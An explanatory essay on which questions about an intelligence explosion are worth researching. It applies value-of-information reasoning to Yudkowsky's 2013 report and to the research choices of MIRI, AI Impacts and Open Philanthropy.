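# Which questions about an intelligence explosion are worth researching

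## What makes a question about the future worth researching?

In an intelligence explosion, artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI, each improvement helps to produce the next, and capability rises far above the human level. The term comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) reports that Good had already described the idea in 1959, and that Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control.

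Recent authors often use the term "recursive self-improvement" instead. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies it both to an AI that edits its own files and to one that builds an entirely new system. The prospect is no longer remote. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published in September 2026, cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that its systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. In the same month, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments to act (Stan, *The window for action may close*, 2026).

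Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman ability. It may be fast or slow, smooth or jerky, and a very fast one is nicknamed FOOM. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. As *Superintelligence 6* summarises his scheme, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one could be over in minutes. Some critics would rather measure takeoff by how much AI safety work can be done during it, according to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, though that is harder to observe. A later definition from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy has takeoff start earlier, when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value), and end when it can automate 100%. Two forecasters who disagree about the length of takeoff may therefore just be using different definitions.

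The speed of takeoff depends heavily on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further an AI improves when it uses its added ability to improve itself. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) introduces this quantity through an analogy with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. That reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces through fission. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. Enrico Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, which left ample time to shut it down. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

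Yudkowsky used the pile to lay out positions in the debate, not as evidence about AI. One position is that each further step in ability requires exponentially more computing work, so the metaphorical k is below 1 and self-improvement dies out. Another is that AIs join a world economy that already grows by reinvesting its output, and growth speeds up gradually, with k slightly above 1. Yudkowsky favoured the view that k is far above 1 because an AI can turn its gains into better algorithms and more hardware without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

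### The 2013 report and its fifth section

Yudkowsky wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. He and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. When it changed its name in January 2013, MIRI (2013) described its mission as ensuring "that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". It also announced that it had passed its conference and rationality training to other organisations and would now only do research.

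The report came out that April. MIRI's notice *"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" Released* described it as a 93-page account of one open problem in the institute's research programme, and Yudkowsky, in *New report*, called it a more compact successor to the "AI Foom Debate" of a few years before. Most of the report consists of arguments for a fast takeoff, drawn from hominid evolution, computer chess and many other subjects. In the fourth section, Yudkowsky proposes restating such arguments as growth curves relating cumulative investment to output, so that the historical record can rule some of them out. He expected even a finished model to give only crude yes-or-no answers to a handful of questions.

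The choice of questions matters a great deal. In the fifth section of his paper, about five pages near the end, Yudkowsky compares what people want to know about an intelligence explosion with what they can probably figure out, and sorts the open questions on that basis. His test is that evidence has value only if one expects that it might change one's policy, by which he means any course of action a decision-maker could choose. He states the test in a sentence and leaves out the derivation, which comes from decision theory.

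### The value of information

The value of information is how much better one expects a decision to turn out if one sees a piece of evidence before deciding. To calculate it, take the expected payoff of the best action chosen after seeing the evidence, and subtract the expected payoff of the best action chosen now. Let $H_i$ be the possible states of the world, $E_k$ the possible results of a study, and $u_{ij}$ the payoff of action $j$ in state $i$. Then

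$$V=\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j \sum_i P(H_i\mid E_k)\,u_{ij}\;-\;\max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,u_{ij}$$

In the first term, the decision-maker picks an action for each result, while in the second they pick one action for all results. They could pick the same action for every result in the first term too, so $V$ cannot be negative as long as the evidence costs nothing. $V$ is zero when the same action is best whatever the study finds.

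Good also published the best-known proof of this, in a three-page note in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces its earlier history. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the theorem independently in 1954. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer brought the idea into statistical practice with *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), which treats the value of sample information. Ronald Howard followed with "Information Value Theory" in 1966.

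In *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa (2002) recalls drawing the problem as a tree with four moves to teach students who knew little mathematics. The decision-maker chooses a study, chance determines its result, the decision-maker acts, and then the truth comes out. One solves the tree backwards, working out the best action for each possible result before asking whether the study was worth choosing.

The formula can be used to calculate the value of perfect information, which is what one would gain from learning the true answer for certain, or the value of sample information, which is what one would gain from a particular dataset that somebody could collect. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, written for people who model health policy, distinguishes the two and treats the value of perfect information about an unknown as the most that further research on it could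 be worth. The value of perfect information is therefore useful mainly as an upper limit. If it is less than the cost of the cheapest relevant study, nobody needs to design the study. A high limit doesn't show that a study is worth doing, because the attainable evidence may be worth a small fraction of that limit, or nothing.

### A worked example

Suppose that a foundation must decide whether to prepare for takeoff early or to wait. If takeoff is fast, early preparation does a lot of good and waiting does none, because the money arrives too late. If takeoff is slow, part of the early work goes to waste, and a foundation that waited can spend on problems that people understand better. With invented payoffs:

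| | Takeoff is fast | Takeoff is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare early | 60 | 40 |
| Wait | 0 | 80 |

The foundation considers fast and slow equally likely, so preparing has an expected payoff of 50 and waiting has an expected payoff of 40. With no further evidence, it prepares.

If it knew which case was coming, it would prepare in the fast case, for a payoff of 60, and wait in the slow case, for a payoff of 80. Its average payoff would be 70, compared with 50 for the best choice it can make without knowing, so perfect information is worth 20.

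No study of takeoff offers certainty. A study might report either "fast" or "slow" and be right two times in three, whichever is true. After a report of "fast", the chance of a fast takeoff rises from one half to two thirds. Preparing is then worth 53.3 and waiting 26.7, so the foundation prepares, as it would have done without the study. After a report of "slow", the chance of a fast takeoff falls to one third. Preparing is then worth 46.7 and waiting 53.3, so the foundation waits instead. Its expected value is 53.3 in either case, which is 3.3 more than the 50 it would expect without the study. That gain is only a sixth of what certainty would be worth, and all of it comes from the "slow" report, because only that report changes the decision.

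A weaker study, one that is right 55% of the time, is worth nothing. If it reports "slow", the chance of a fast takeoff falls to 0.45, where preparing (49) still beats waiting (44). The two options break even at a chance of 0.4, and neither result brings the foundation's estimate below that. The study would move the foundation's beliefs in the right direction on average, but the foundation would prepare whatever the result. In this example, a study has value only if it is right more than 60% of the time. Each percentage point of accuracy above that adds half a point of payoff, so a study that is right 80% of the time is worth 10.

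However, average accuracy is a poor guide to a project's value. A long-shot project might have a one in ten chance of settling the question and otherwise find nothing. Someone who relied on its answer when it had one, and tossed a coin otherwise, would also be right 55% of the time. Yet this project is worth 2, a tenth of the value of certainty, because its answer, if it finds one, is strong enough to act on. For a funder choosing between many faint clues and a small chance of a decisive one, whether an answer would be strong enough to act on can matter more than average accuracy.

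### What a question has to satisfy

The arithmetic gives three conditions, and the value of research on a question is zero if any of them fails.

A question is worth researching only if the person deciding is unsure of the answer. If the foundation were already sure that takeoff would be fast, no result could change its view.

A question worth researching must be tractable, meaning that affordable research on it has a reasonable chance of producing evidence strong enough to matter. The 55% study shows that such strong evidence can be hard to get. Knowing the date of an intelligence explosion would be valuable, but Yudkowsky thought the question was not tractable. Questions about the feedback loop itself still face this difficulty. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI research could keep accelerating without growth in computing power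 or the number of human researchers. He notes that the field has no agreed way to measure the automation of AI research and no clear idea of what data it would need to measure the loop.

At least one possible result of the research must also change what the decision-maker does. If the payoff of waiting under a slow takeoff is lowered from 80 to 30, preparing becomes the better choice in both columns. Even certainty about the speed of takeoff is then worth nothing to this foundation. A researcher can check this condition before starting by listing the results a study might produce and asking what anyone would do differently after each.

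One objection is that nobody can honestly put a single number on the chance of a fast takeoff. A forecaster might say only that it is between 30% and 60%, a range that includes the break-even point. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem, which guarantees that free evidence never does harm, does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible decision theories for handling them. Yudkowsky argues that even "I don't know" has to correspond to some probability distribution, if a very broad one. The third condition seems to survive either way, because a study has not improved the decision if every possible result leaves the same action in place. But the objection casts doubt on Good's guarantee and on any precise figure for the value of the evidence.

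### Who is deciding, and at what cost

The value of a study also depends on who will use it. Suppose a second foundation faces the same payoffs but puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 90%. The study that is right two times in three is worthless to this foundation, because after a report of "slow" the chance is still about 82%, too high to justify waiting. The foundation would wait only if the study reporting "slow" were right more than 93% of the time, and even a study that was always right would be worth only 4. Yudkowsky was in a similar position. He already gave FOOM a high probability, and wrote that a formal model confirming it would not change his plans.

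Overconfidence does harm that is easy to miss, because people who are too sure of an answer tend to see little point in checking it. Raiffa and Schlaifer found such overconfidence when they collected probability judgements from engineers and marketing specialists. The ranges that should have contained the true value half the time contained it about a third of the time. If AI forecasters are no better calibrated, they will often underestimate what research is worth to them.

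The money and time a study takes must be subtracted from its value. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, an analysis of whether a further clinical trial would be worthwhile, counts both the money spent on research and the delay in acting on its recommendations. Delay matters especially when the question is how soon something will happen. Suppose that the first foundation waits for the results of the two-in-three study, and that preparing this late is worth 50 under a fast takeoff instead of 60. The expected value of waiting is then 50, the same as preparing at once, so the delay eliminates the gain of 3.3 even before the money spent on the study is subtracted.

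## Which questions did Yudkowsky think could be answered?

Yudkowsky did no arithmetic of this kind. He sorted the nine questions in his fifth section by judgement.

| His view in 2013 | Questions |
|---|---|
| Research might produce new information | Could an AI below the human level set off an intelligence explosion? How steep is self-improvement near the human level? Is early growth smooth or jerky? |
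| He has an opinion but wants a formal argument | Is human intelligence the limit of the possible? Does Good's argument hold? Is the explosion local or global? |
| Strong data are unlikely | How much time remains? What are smarter researchers worth, compared with a thousand times the computing power? What is the top warning sign? |

He wrote much more about why the answers would matter than about how anyone would find them.

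### How much time remains

Yudkowsky wrote that everyone at MIRI would love to know how long general progress in AI will take to produce an intelligence explosion, but he saw no way to get strong evidence about the date. His main example was a hardware forecast that had come true.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec used what scientists then knew about the visual cortex to estimate the computing power of the human brain. He put it at about a hundred teraflops, or a hundred trillion operations per second, and argued that Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power, would continue until supercomputers were that fast. They reached that speed in 2008, several years earlier than he had predicted, and no human-level AI appeared. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the problem was mostly software. He added that even if hardware were the obstacle, "a predictable number times an unpredictable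 number is an unpredictable number", because nobody could estimate the amount of hardware required nearly as well as they could project Moore's Law.

That last argument is weaker than it seems. If computing power doubles every $d$ years, and the highest plausible hardware requirement is $R$ times the lowest, the uncertainty about the date is $d\log_2 R$ years. With a doubling every 18 months, a thousandfold uncertainty about hardware adds about 15 years of uncertainty about the date, and a millionfold uncertainty adds about 30. A planner could still use a range like that. The argument about software is harder to answer, because nobody had a trend like Moore's Law for predicting when the missing ideas would be found.

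Yudkowsky expected a formal model of AI timelines to show mainly that the date depends on many uncertain things, and so is very uncertain itself. But even a very wide estimate can change a decision. Suppose a project is useful only if AI arrives before 2050. Someone whose median estimate is 2035 thinks that is more likely than not, however wide their range, while someone whose median is 2080 thinks it is less likely than not.

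Those were roughly the medians of Yudkowsky and his colleague Carl Shulman. Neither thought he could predict the date to within a decade, but Yudkowsky found the 45-year gap between their medians too large to ignore. When a reader asked to see the calculation behind 2035, Yudkowsky replied that he might remove the dates and give only the gap, because trying to time the explosion was in many ways "a huge distraction". The reader pointed out that he had said the date affected how he divided resources between MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a training organisation. Yudkowsky had told Shulman that a median near the end of the century would lead him to put almost all his current time and funding into launching CFAR. By his own test, then, the date was relevant to policy, even at a precision of half a century.

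### Where he hoped for new information

Yudkowsky asked whether an AI less intelligent than its designers could set off an intelligence explosion, since it might be able to modify itself more easily than people can modify themselves. The answer affects how early people should worry. He listed this question among those with a reasonable chance of new information, but admitted that he didn't see how anyone could obtain it. He only knew of no strong argument that people had to stay ignorant. This suggests that the question belongs with those unlikely to yield strong data.

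Yudkowsky could at least set some limits. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced human intelligence after trying perhaps $10^{30}$ to $10^{40}$ organisms, so a process with enough brute force need not be intelligent. At the other extreme, he imagined an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking faster than any human and working on many lines of research in parallel. If that AI couldn't build something better than itself, neither could humans. He placed his median well above an improved optimising compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) and well below the fast von Neumann. He said the estimate mostly reflected prior ignorance.

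He also appealed to Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event that has never happened. AI developers keep building systems that search more possibilities than anything equally intelligent has searched before. Each such advance might set off FOOM, but none has so far. After $n$ advances without FOOM, the rule gives a chance of $1/(n+2)$ that the next one sets it off, and $m/(n+m+1)$ that at least one of the next $m$ does. If there have been 20 such advances, the chance is about 5% for the next one but about 49% for the next 20 together. Nobody knows how to count the advances, so these figures only illustrate why the absence of FOOM so far is much more reassuring about the next system than about the next few decades.

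One reader of Yudkowsky's announcement asked whether human researchers would set the pace until an AI was more intelligent than the largest group of them. That threshold would be well above the intelligence of a single researcher, by an amount that depends on how well groups scale. Another participant thought that teams of up to five people did fairly well, but that much larger ones had sharply diminishing returns.

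The slope of self-improvement near the human level determines whether the world will have time to react once AI is obviously capable. Yudkowsky described two ways the slope could be shallow there. An AI might have used up the easy gains in improving itself to the human level, or human researchers might have brought it to that level when it had hardly begun to improve itself.

Smooth growth would let people worry less about promising AI systems that are still improving slowly. But physical continuity isn't enough, as Fermi's nuclear pile shows. Each time Fermi's team pulled the control rod out a little further, the neutron count rose and then levelled off, until the last pull, of twelve inches, when it kept climbing. Someone who knew only the earlier readings would have expected it to level off again. Fermi understood what the neutrons were doing, so he could announce beforehand that it wouldn't.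 This suggests that a smooth record of AI progress is reassuring only if researchers also understand what produces it.

### Questions he wanted to settle for other people

Yudkowsky already believed that AI could go far beyond human intelligence and that Good's argument was broadly right. He wanted formal versions of his arguments mainly because outside academics would find them easier to approach. To him, a model was valuable because there was a small chance it would prove him wrong, since confirmation would change nothing. He mostly expected a model to confirm FOOM or, in early attempts, to be inconclusive. He admitted that if a trustworthy-looking model ruled out FOOM, he would probably expect to find a problem in it, though he would try not to hold it to a higher standard.

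Research meant to persuade people can be worth funding, but only if they believe the argument and it affects their decisions. Sceptics have good reason to discount a model from an institute that expects a particular answer, unless they think the institute would have published the opposite result just as readily. Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. He wrote that MIRI would need considerable trust that a researcher had no strong bias in any direction, including towards neutral or uncertain conclusions.

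Yudkowsky's readers addressed whether human intelligence is the limit with a simpler argument than any based on growth curves. One described losing working memory in a stroke. This reader could still manage simple problems, but not a second level of indirection. The argument is that people can in principle understand a system of any complexity, but can hold only fairly simple models in mind without aids, so a mind with a much larger working memory could be smarter in a way that matters. This is only an anecdote about human minds, but it is a good reason to doubt that human intelligence is the maximum.

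Yudkowsky was less sure whether the explosion would happen inside one AI or across a world economy of many AI projects trading with one another. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, which helped persuade him that the second outcome was at least thinkable. The question interested him little because he would try to build a single safe AI in either case. The answer might matter far more to other decision-makers, such as a government that has to choose between backing one project and regulating an entire industry.

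### Where he expected no strong data

Yudkowsky thought strong data was unlikely on two questions besides the date. The first was whether an AI project gains more from smarter researchers or from a thousand times as much computing power. He observed elsewhere in the report that people could use the answer to judge which of the two a well-intentioned project needed more. The second was what an AI project looks like just before it goes FOOM. Nobody can observe this directly until a project has gone FOOM, which is too late for a warning.

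Yudkowsky gave two possible reasons for pessimism, that strong data might not be available or that microeconomic methods might not help much, but he didn't say which reason applied to which question. The limits of microeconomic methods are no reason to give up on a question. For example, a company that runs many AI projects could compare the ones with better researchers to the ones with more hardware, even if economic theory doesn't help. So at least part of the question about researchers and computing power looks easier to answer than its place in his list suggests.

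### From informal arguments to a model

Yudkowsky's method for producing answers was to turn each position in the debate into growth curves, and he divided the work into three steps.

In the first step, the researcher examines a single position on its own terms, writing down the growth curves it assumes, the historical facts that supposedly rule out the alternatives, and any assumptions about how regular the curves are or how they constrain one another. This can reveal that an argument depends on a curve with a suspicious kink, but it can't settle who is right.

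When readers checked his draft, Yudkowsky discovered that even a simple position is hard to formalise. He wanted to express the view that self-improvement dies out because returns grow only with the logarithm of the cognitive work invested, $w$. He wrote this as $\log w + \log\log w + \dots$. Readers objected that repeated logarithms eventually turn negative, after which the next one is undefined. In the corrected version, an AI invests $w$ and gets back $\log w$, then invests both and gets back $\log(w+\log w)$, and so on. If $w$ is 100, the successive returns are 4.61, 4.65 and 4.65, so improvement stops almost at once.

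Yudkowsky also suggested the equation $dy/dt = \log y$, where $y$ is ability, as more faithful to his later arguments. Under that equation the AI keeps improving forever at a nearly constant rate, which only doubles as $y$ rises from 100 to 10,000. The other version also expresses the idea that returns are logarithmic, but in it the AI hits a ceiling. People arguing in words could easily miss this difference, which is the best reason to do step one.

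Step two combines the positions in a common model. This would mainly produce a large table showing which assumptions lead to which outcomes, and which historical observations seem to contradict them. The researcher should not yet judge which position is most plausible.

In step three, the researcher tries to describe what everyone ought to believe given the evidence. The researcher starts with a range of curves broad enough to contain something like the truth and gives more weight to simple and regular ones, then uses history to rule out some combinations of curves and change the weight of others. The forecast is based on all the combinations that remain, whereas ordinary curve-fitting picks the curve that fits best. Finally, the researcher changes or deletes parts of the model to see how much the answers change.

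Yudkowsky expected only a few crude answers from such a model, which makes sense because data are scarce. Many different curves will fit the data, and they will disagree about most details, so the model can support only conclusions that nearly all of them share. He thought FOOM was one such conclusion, because in his view history contradicts most regular curves that lead anywhere else. He did not claim to know how fast it would be. He also warned that macroeconomists have long had formal models and still argue about them, and he said he would trust a complicated model much more if its argument also had a simple version.

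Yudkowsky thought the three steps together would make at least a PhD thesis. One reader of his announcement proposed starting with a few months of student-level simulations, as a low-effort way to find the weak points. The reader wrote that astrophysicists had found it fairly easy to model an exploding star except for the moment of ignition, which showed them where the difficulty lay.

### Three kinds of useful result

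For any proposition X about the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky wanted to hear of any strong conclusion, and he described three.

"Definitely not X" means that X requires growth curves that conflict with history, or that change shape for no reason as soon as they leave the range people have observed. Yudkowsky expected this answer for the idea that AI will advance to the human level and then stop.

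Yudkowsky used "definitely X" to mean that nearly every model that fits history leads to X without further adjustment. He thought his own argument for an intelligence explosion should take this form.

The remaining possibility is that nobody can know. All plausible models might show that X depends heavily on other quantities that nobody can find out. A rational person should then spread their probability widely and prepare for several outcomes. This counts against any forecast that depends on a quantity falling in a narrow range. If a quantity could lie anywhere across six powers of ten, each equally likely, the chance that it falls within a factor of three of some chosen value is at most about 16%.

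The researcher Katja Grace found a gap in this last kind of result, and Yudkowsky added her point in a footnote. Even if nobody can calculate X from its causes, X may still correlate with something people can observe. A doctor who knows nothing about a child's genes can still make a useful guess at the child's adult height from the parents' heights. Yudkowsky called the point fair but didn't revise his view of timelines, where it matters most. He had told Shulman that if AI arrived only in 2120, he would conclude, among other things, that Moore's Law had nearly stopped within 10 to 20 years of 2013. People can check whether that happened long before 2120. To show that nobody can know the date, one would have to rule out every such indicator.

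### Objections to the framework

One reader of Yudkowsky's draft could not tell what units "cognitive work" was measured in, which matters because a growth curve needs a quantity on each axis. His method lets proponents of each position choose their own measures of investment and output. That helps in step one, but in step two somebody has to convert these to a common measure. A later objection is that returns may differ greatly between subhuman, human and superhuman ability, so no single k would describe the whole range. The usual answer is that the returns near existing and soon-to-exist AI systems matter most. This is reasonable, but it makes forecasts of how far an explosion would go much less secure than forecasts of whether one would start.

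A contributor to Econlib (2013), commenting on Yudkowsky's earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, objected that self-reinforcing processes in the real world always level off. The same writer noted that highly intelligent people who devote their lives to studying intelligence don't seem to get any smarter. Yudkowsky's report contains an answer to the second point, which is that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. The first point doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because the process could level off far above human intelligence.

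Another reader of Yudkowsky's announcement wanted more computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. If designing better molecules or better AI means solving problems that are intractable in general, growth might be slow. The reply was that natural selection found working proteins without solving the hardest cases, and that an AI also needs only better designs, not the best possible ones. This seems right, though it doesn't show how quickly an AI would find better designs.

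The most useful criticism concerns the speed of research. In a deliberately naive extrapolation, Yudkowsky supposed that human researchers double computing speed every 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on those computers, the next doubling would take 9 months and the one after that 4.5, and speed would become infinite after 36 months. A reader of Yudkowsky's draft pointed out that computers already do much of the work of chip design, and that growth hasn't exploded because people still do the rest. If people do a tenth of the work at a constant speed, even infinitely fast computers make the whole process only ten times as fast, and a doubling never takes less than 1.8 months. Even if computers did all the work of design, the factories would still have to be built. Yudkowsky thought an AI could improve a great deal before it needed any, but the reader found his case against physical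 bottlenecks unconvincing.

*Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) adds that education, software and the internet had been making the engineers behind Moore's Law more productive all along. If so, the steady doubling took ever more effective research to sustain, and faster researchers would speed up progress less than the naive calculation implies. The blog post also treats the intelligence explosion as already under way, with machines gradually taking over more of the work from people. That view makes the slope of self-improvement easier to study, because researchers can measure how much computers already speed up the design of better computers without waiting for human-level AI.

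## How did MIRI, AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy choose what to study?

### MIRI: valuable, but hard to buy

Yudkowsky spent most of January to March 2013 on his report, and his colleague Carl Shulman planned to spend nearly all of that year on similar work. MIRI called this strategic research, meaning research on how the future is likely to unfold and which actions would improve it. But in April MIRI decided to give strategic research a minority of its research budget and put most of its effort into the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its name for a stably self-improving AI with humane values (MIRI, 2013).

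MIRI still thought that good strategic research was very valuable, but it was hard to get because very few people knew enough to contribute, and newcomers struggled to catch up because nobody had written up most of the existing analysis clearly. MIRI also believed that it had a comparative advantage in the mathematics, and that academics would take up a mathematical problem more readily. Strategic research is speculative and rests on assumptions that other researchers may not share, whereas a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without caring about AI risk. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft of one result within hours of MIRI posting it.

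These reasons are about how hard the answers are to get and who can get them. MIRI did not argue that the answers would not change its plans.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, wrote in MIRI's review of its 2013 research that most projects had moved his views only slightly, because it was difficult to find strong evidence about AI timelines or takeoff speed without a lot of work. He thought it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to get a 2:1 update about one strategically relevant variable.

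In the worked example, the two-in-three study gave the first foundation a 2:1 update. The second foundation, which put the chance of a fast takeoff at 90%, would need four such updates in the same direction before it chose to wait. At Muehlhauser's rate, those four updates would take forty theses. His figure was only an impression, but it shows how much work he expected this evidence to take. He concluded that the field needed more researchers, because the stakes were so high.

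He also compared the staff time each format took. An expert interview took a few hours, while an in-depth blog post took 10 to 60. He judged interviews highly efficient for some purposes and planned to publish at least four a month. But MIRI had no measure of how much anyone learned from either format, and the interviews he cited as informative, on Moore's Law and automated mathematical reasoning, had also produced small updates.

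By mid-2014 Muehlhauser was more confident in the shift to mathematics. Under *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI would finish a few pending strategic projects and then leave most such work to others, chiefly the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024. He cited MIRI's progress on many mathematical fronts as evidence that its technical agenda was highly tractable. But progress on the problems MIRI chose is weak evidence that solving them will make AI safe.

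### What one commissioned study found

Yudkowsky had hoped that other researchers would take up his questions, but Muehlhauser could name only one study that the 2013 report had made possible, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which MIRI had to commission.

Grace collected performance records for logic solvers, chess, Go, physics simulations, the factoring of large numbers, industrial optimisation and machine learning. She then tried to work out how much of the progress came from better algorithms and how much from faster hardware. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points (the standard chess rating) a year for four decades, roughly half of it from hardware. Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. The largest number anyone had factored had grown by about 5.5 digits a year, while the available computing power rose ten-thousandfold over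 two decades. Where she could compare the two, algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware.

That was useful because Yudkowsky had blamed software for the failure of hardware-based forecasts, and hardly anyone had measured software progress. But the estimates were noisy, and Grace had noticed some of the examples because they had improved so much. She also measured how performance changed over time but not how much research effort went in. A growth curve requires both, so her study could not show the returns on that effort.

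MIRI returned to strategy a decade later. In 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, which it no longer expected to succeed in time. Its governance agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), sorts research questions by four possible responses to advanced AI:

- Countries build the means to switch off dangerous AI development, and eventually agree to halt it.
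- The United States races to build advanced AI in a national project and tries to control development elsewhere.
- Governments regulate lightly, much as they do today.
- Countries hold back one another's projects through sabotage and the threat of it.

Barnett and Scher chose the questions that matter most in each scenario, such as how countries could verify that others were keeping an agreement. They consider the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in every scenario except the one that leads to a halt. Most of their questions are therefore about how to carry out a policy, whereas Yudkowsky's earlier questions were about what an intelligence explosion would be like. A government that hasn't yet decided whether to seek a halt also needs answers to questions like Yudkowsky's.

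### AI Impacts: breaking big questions into small ones

Grace went on to lead AI Impacts, a small research group that publishes its best guesses about the future of AI. The key questions listed in AI Impacts (2020) overlap a good deal with Yudkowsky's. They include when human-level AI will arrive, how fast progress will be near that level, how much automation will speed up AI development, and what warning people will get.

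AI Impacts handles important but intractable questions by splitting them into smaller ones until researchers reach something they can look up or calculate. Grace (2022) describes the group's website as a set of trees, with hard, decision-relevant questions at the root. The answers at the leaves have little use on their own, but they support conclusions closer to the root.

One of the top-level questions is whether AI progress will jump at around the human level. The answer depends partly on how often technologies have jumped in the past, which depends on individual cases. One of the questions at the lowest level is whether penicillin caused a sudden change in the trend for syphilis.

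For each case, AI Impacts picked a measure of performance, worked out its previous rate of progress, and calculated how many years of progress at that rate the jump represented. A record that had been rising by one unit a year and then jumped by 100 would count as a 100-year discontinuity. By 2020 the researchers had found ten events with robust discontinuities of more than 100 years in at least one interesting measure, and 53 others with smaller or less certain ones. The ten included the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Penicillin was not among them; deaths from syphilis in the United States fell steeply, but without a discontinuity of even ten years.

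This shows that large jumps happen, but their frequency is harder to estimate. AI Impacts looked for events that people already suspected of being discontinuous, so ordinary technologies probably jump less often than those in its sample. Whether a technology jumped also depends on the measure used. Nuclear weapons released vastly more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in the energy they delivered per dollar. Anyone asking whether AI will jump therefore has to specify a measure, and studies of past technologies can't establish which measure will matter.

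The tree is weakest where researchers use answers to narrow questions to answer broader ones. A researcher can be almost certain about syphilis deaths and still learn very little about AI, because each step to a broader question requires a judgement about how similar the cases are. The narrow answers are still useful when people argue from false examples. Grace observed that impressive technologies generally don't cause large discontinuities in particular measures, which weakens the case for expecting a discontinuity from AI merely because it is impressive.

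### Is understanding worth more than acting?

Grace's 2022 essay also contains the fullest defence of this kind of research. She argued that one more person with general skills would probably do more good by improving everyone's understanding of AI risk than by joining the best available effort to reduce it. She guessed that ten to a hundred times as much labour went into reducing the risk as into understanding it. AI Impacts had listed about a hundred projects that nobody was doing, and influential people were asking for help assessing the situation. She admitted that she wavered between thinking work on understanding was better and thinking it was only almost as good.

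Much of her argument applies the test Yudkowsky used. If advanced AI were five years away, she would favour planning with the people likely to build it and trying to align systems much like existing ones. If it were 20 years away, she would favour slower basic research and building a movement. With 100 years, she would favour improving the institutions that respond to risks in general.

But she didn't entirely trust that test. She compared AI risk to an unknown danger in a dark corridor. Even if someone had worked out that the right response to a dragon, a cliff and a tar pit was the same, she would still very much want some light. Taken literally, this conflicts with the rule that evidence has no value if every result would lead to the same action. She resolves most of this conflict by explaining that someone who can see will make many small choices better, including choices nobody thought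 to list beforehand. A list of possible decisions therefore tends to understate the value of general understanding, though it is hard to say by how much, and a researcher could use the same argument to justify almost any project.

Muehlhauser's ten theses suggest a stronger objection. Grace's ratio shows that few people work on understanding, but that may be because the work yields so little. A hundred unstarted projects are no help if each would barely change anyone's estimate. Grace replied that nobody had tried on a serious scale. Climate science had a huge number of researchers working for decades, while AI Impacts had two full-time staff. That fairly answers people who think the subject is exhausted, but it doesn't establish that a larger effort would get better evidence, especially since climate scientists could measure the climate they were trying to predict.

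### Open Philanthropy: questions that would move money

Muehlhauser had by then moved to Open Philanthropy, which could use the answers more directly because it had money to allocate. His *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (2015, revised 2016) reviewed the evidence on when machines would be able to do most jobs, to inform Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk. One precise version of this milestone was a machine that, with up to six months' training, could match the median worker in 95% of occupations at no more than 10,000 times the cost.

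The best survey Muehlhauser found had asked the hundred most-cited living AI scientists. Their median date for a 50% chance of such AI was 2050, but the mean was 2072 and the standard deviation was 110 years. Forecasts based on the computing power of the brain were no more precise. One method implied that enough computing power could already be rented for about $3 an hour, and another put the key date between 2042 and 2087. The surveys and the hardware forecasts broadly agreed, but he thought well-known hardware forecasts might have influenced the experts.

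He said people knew "very little" about timelines. His own 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years, and he expected that if he forgot that estimate and tried again, he might say 15 to 90.

Muehlhauser also noticed that when he persuaded another forecaster to change a premise, such as how to extrapolate from the field's underfunded past, the forecaster's overall estimate rarely changed. He suspected that the same might be true of his own. If forecasts rest on intuition and the stated reasons have little effect on them, even an excellent study of those reasons will change few decisions.

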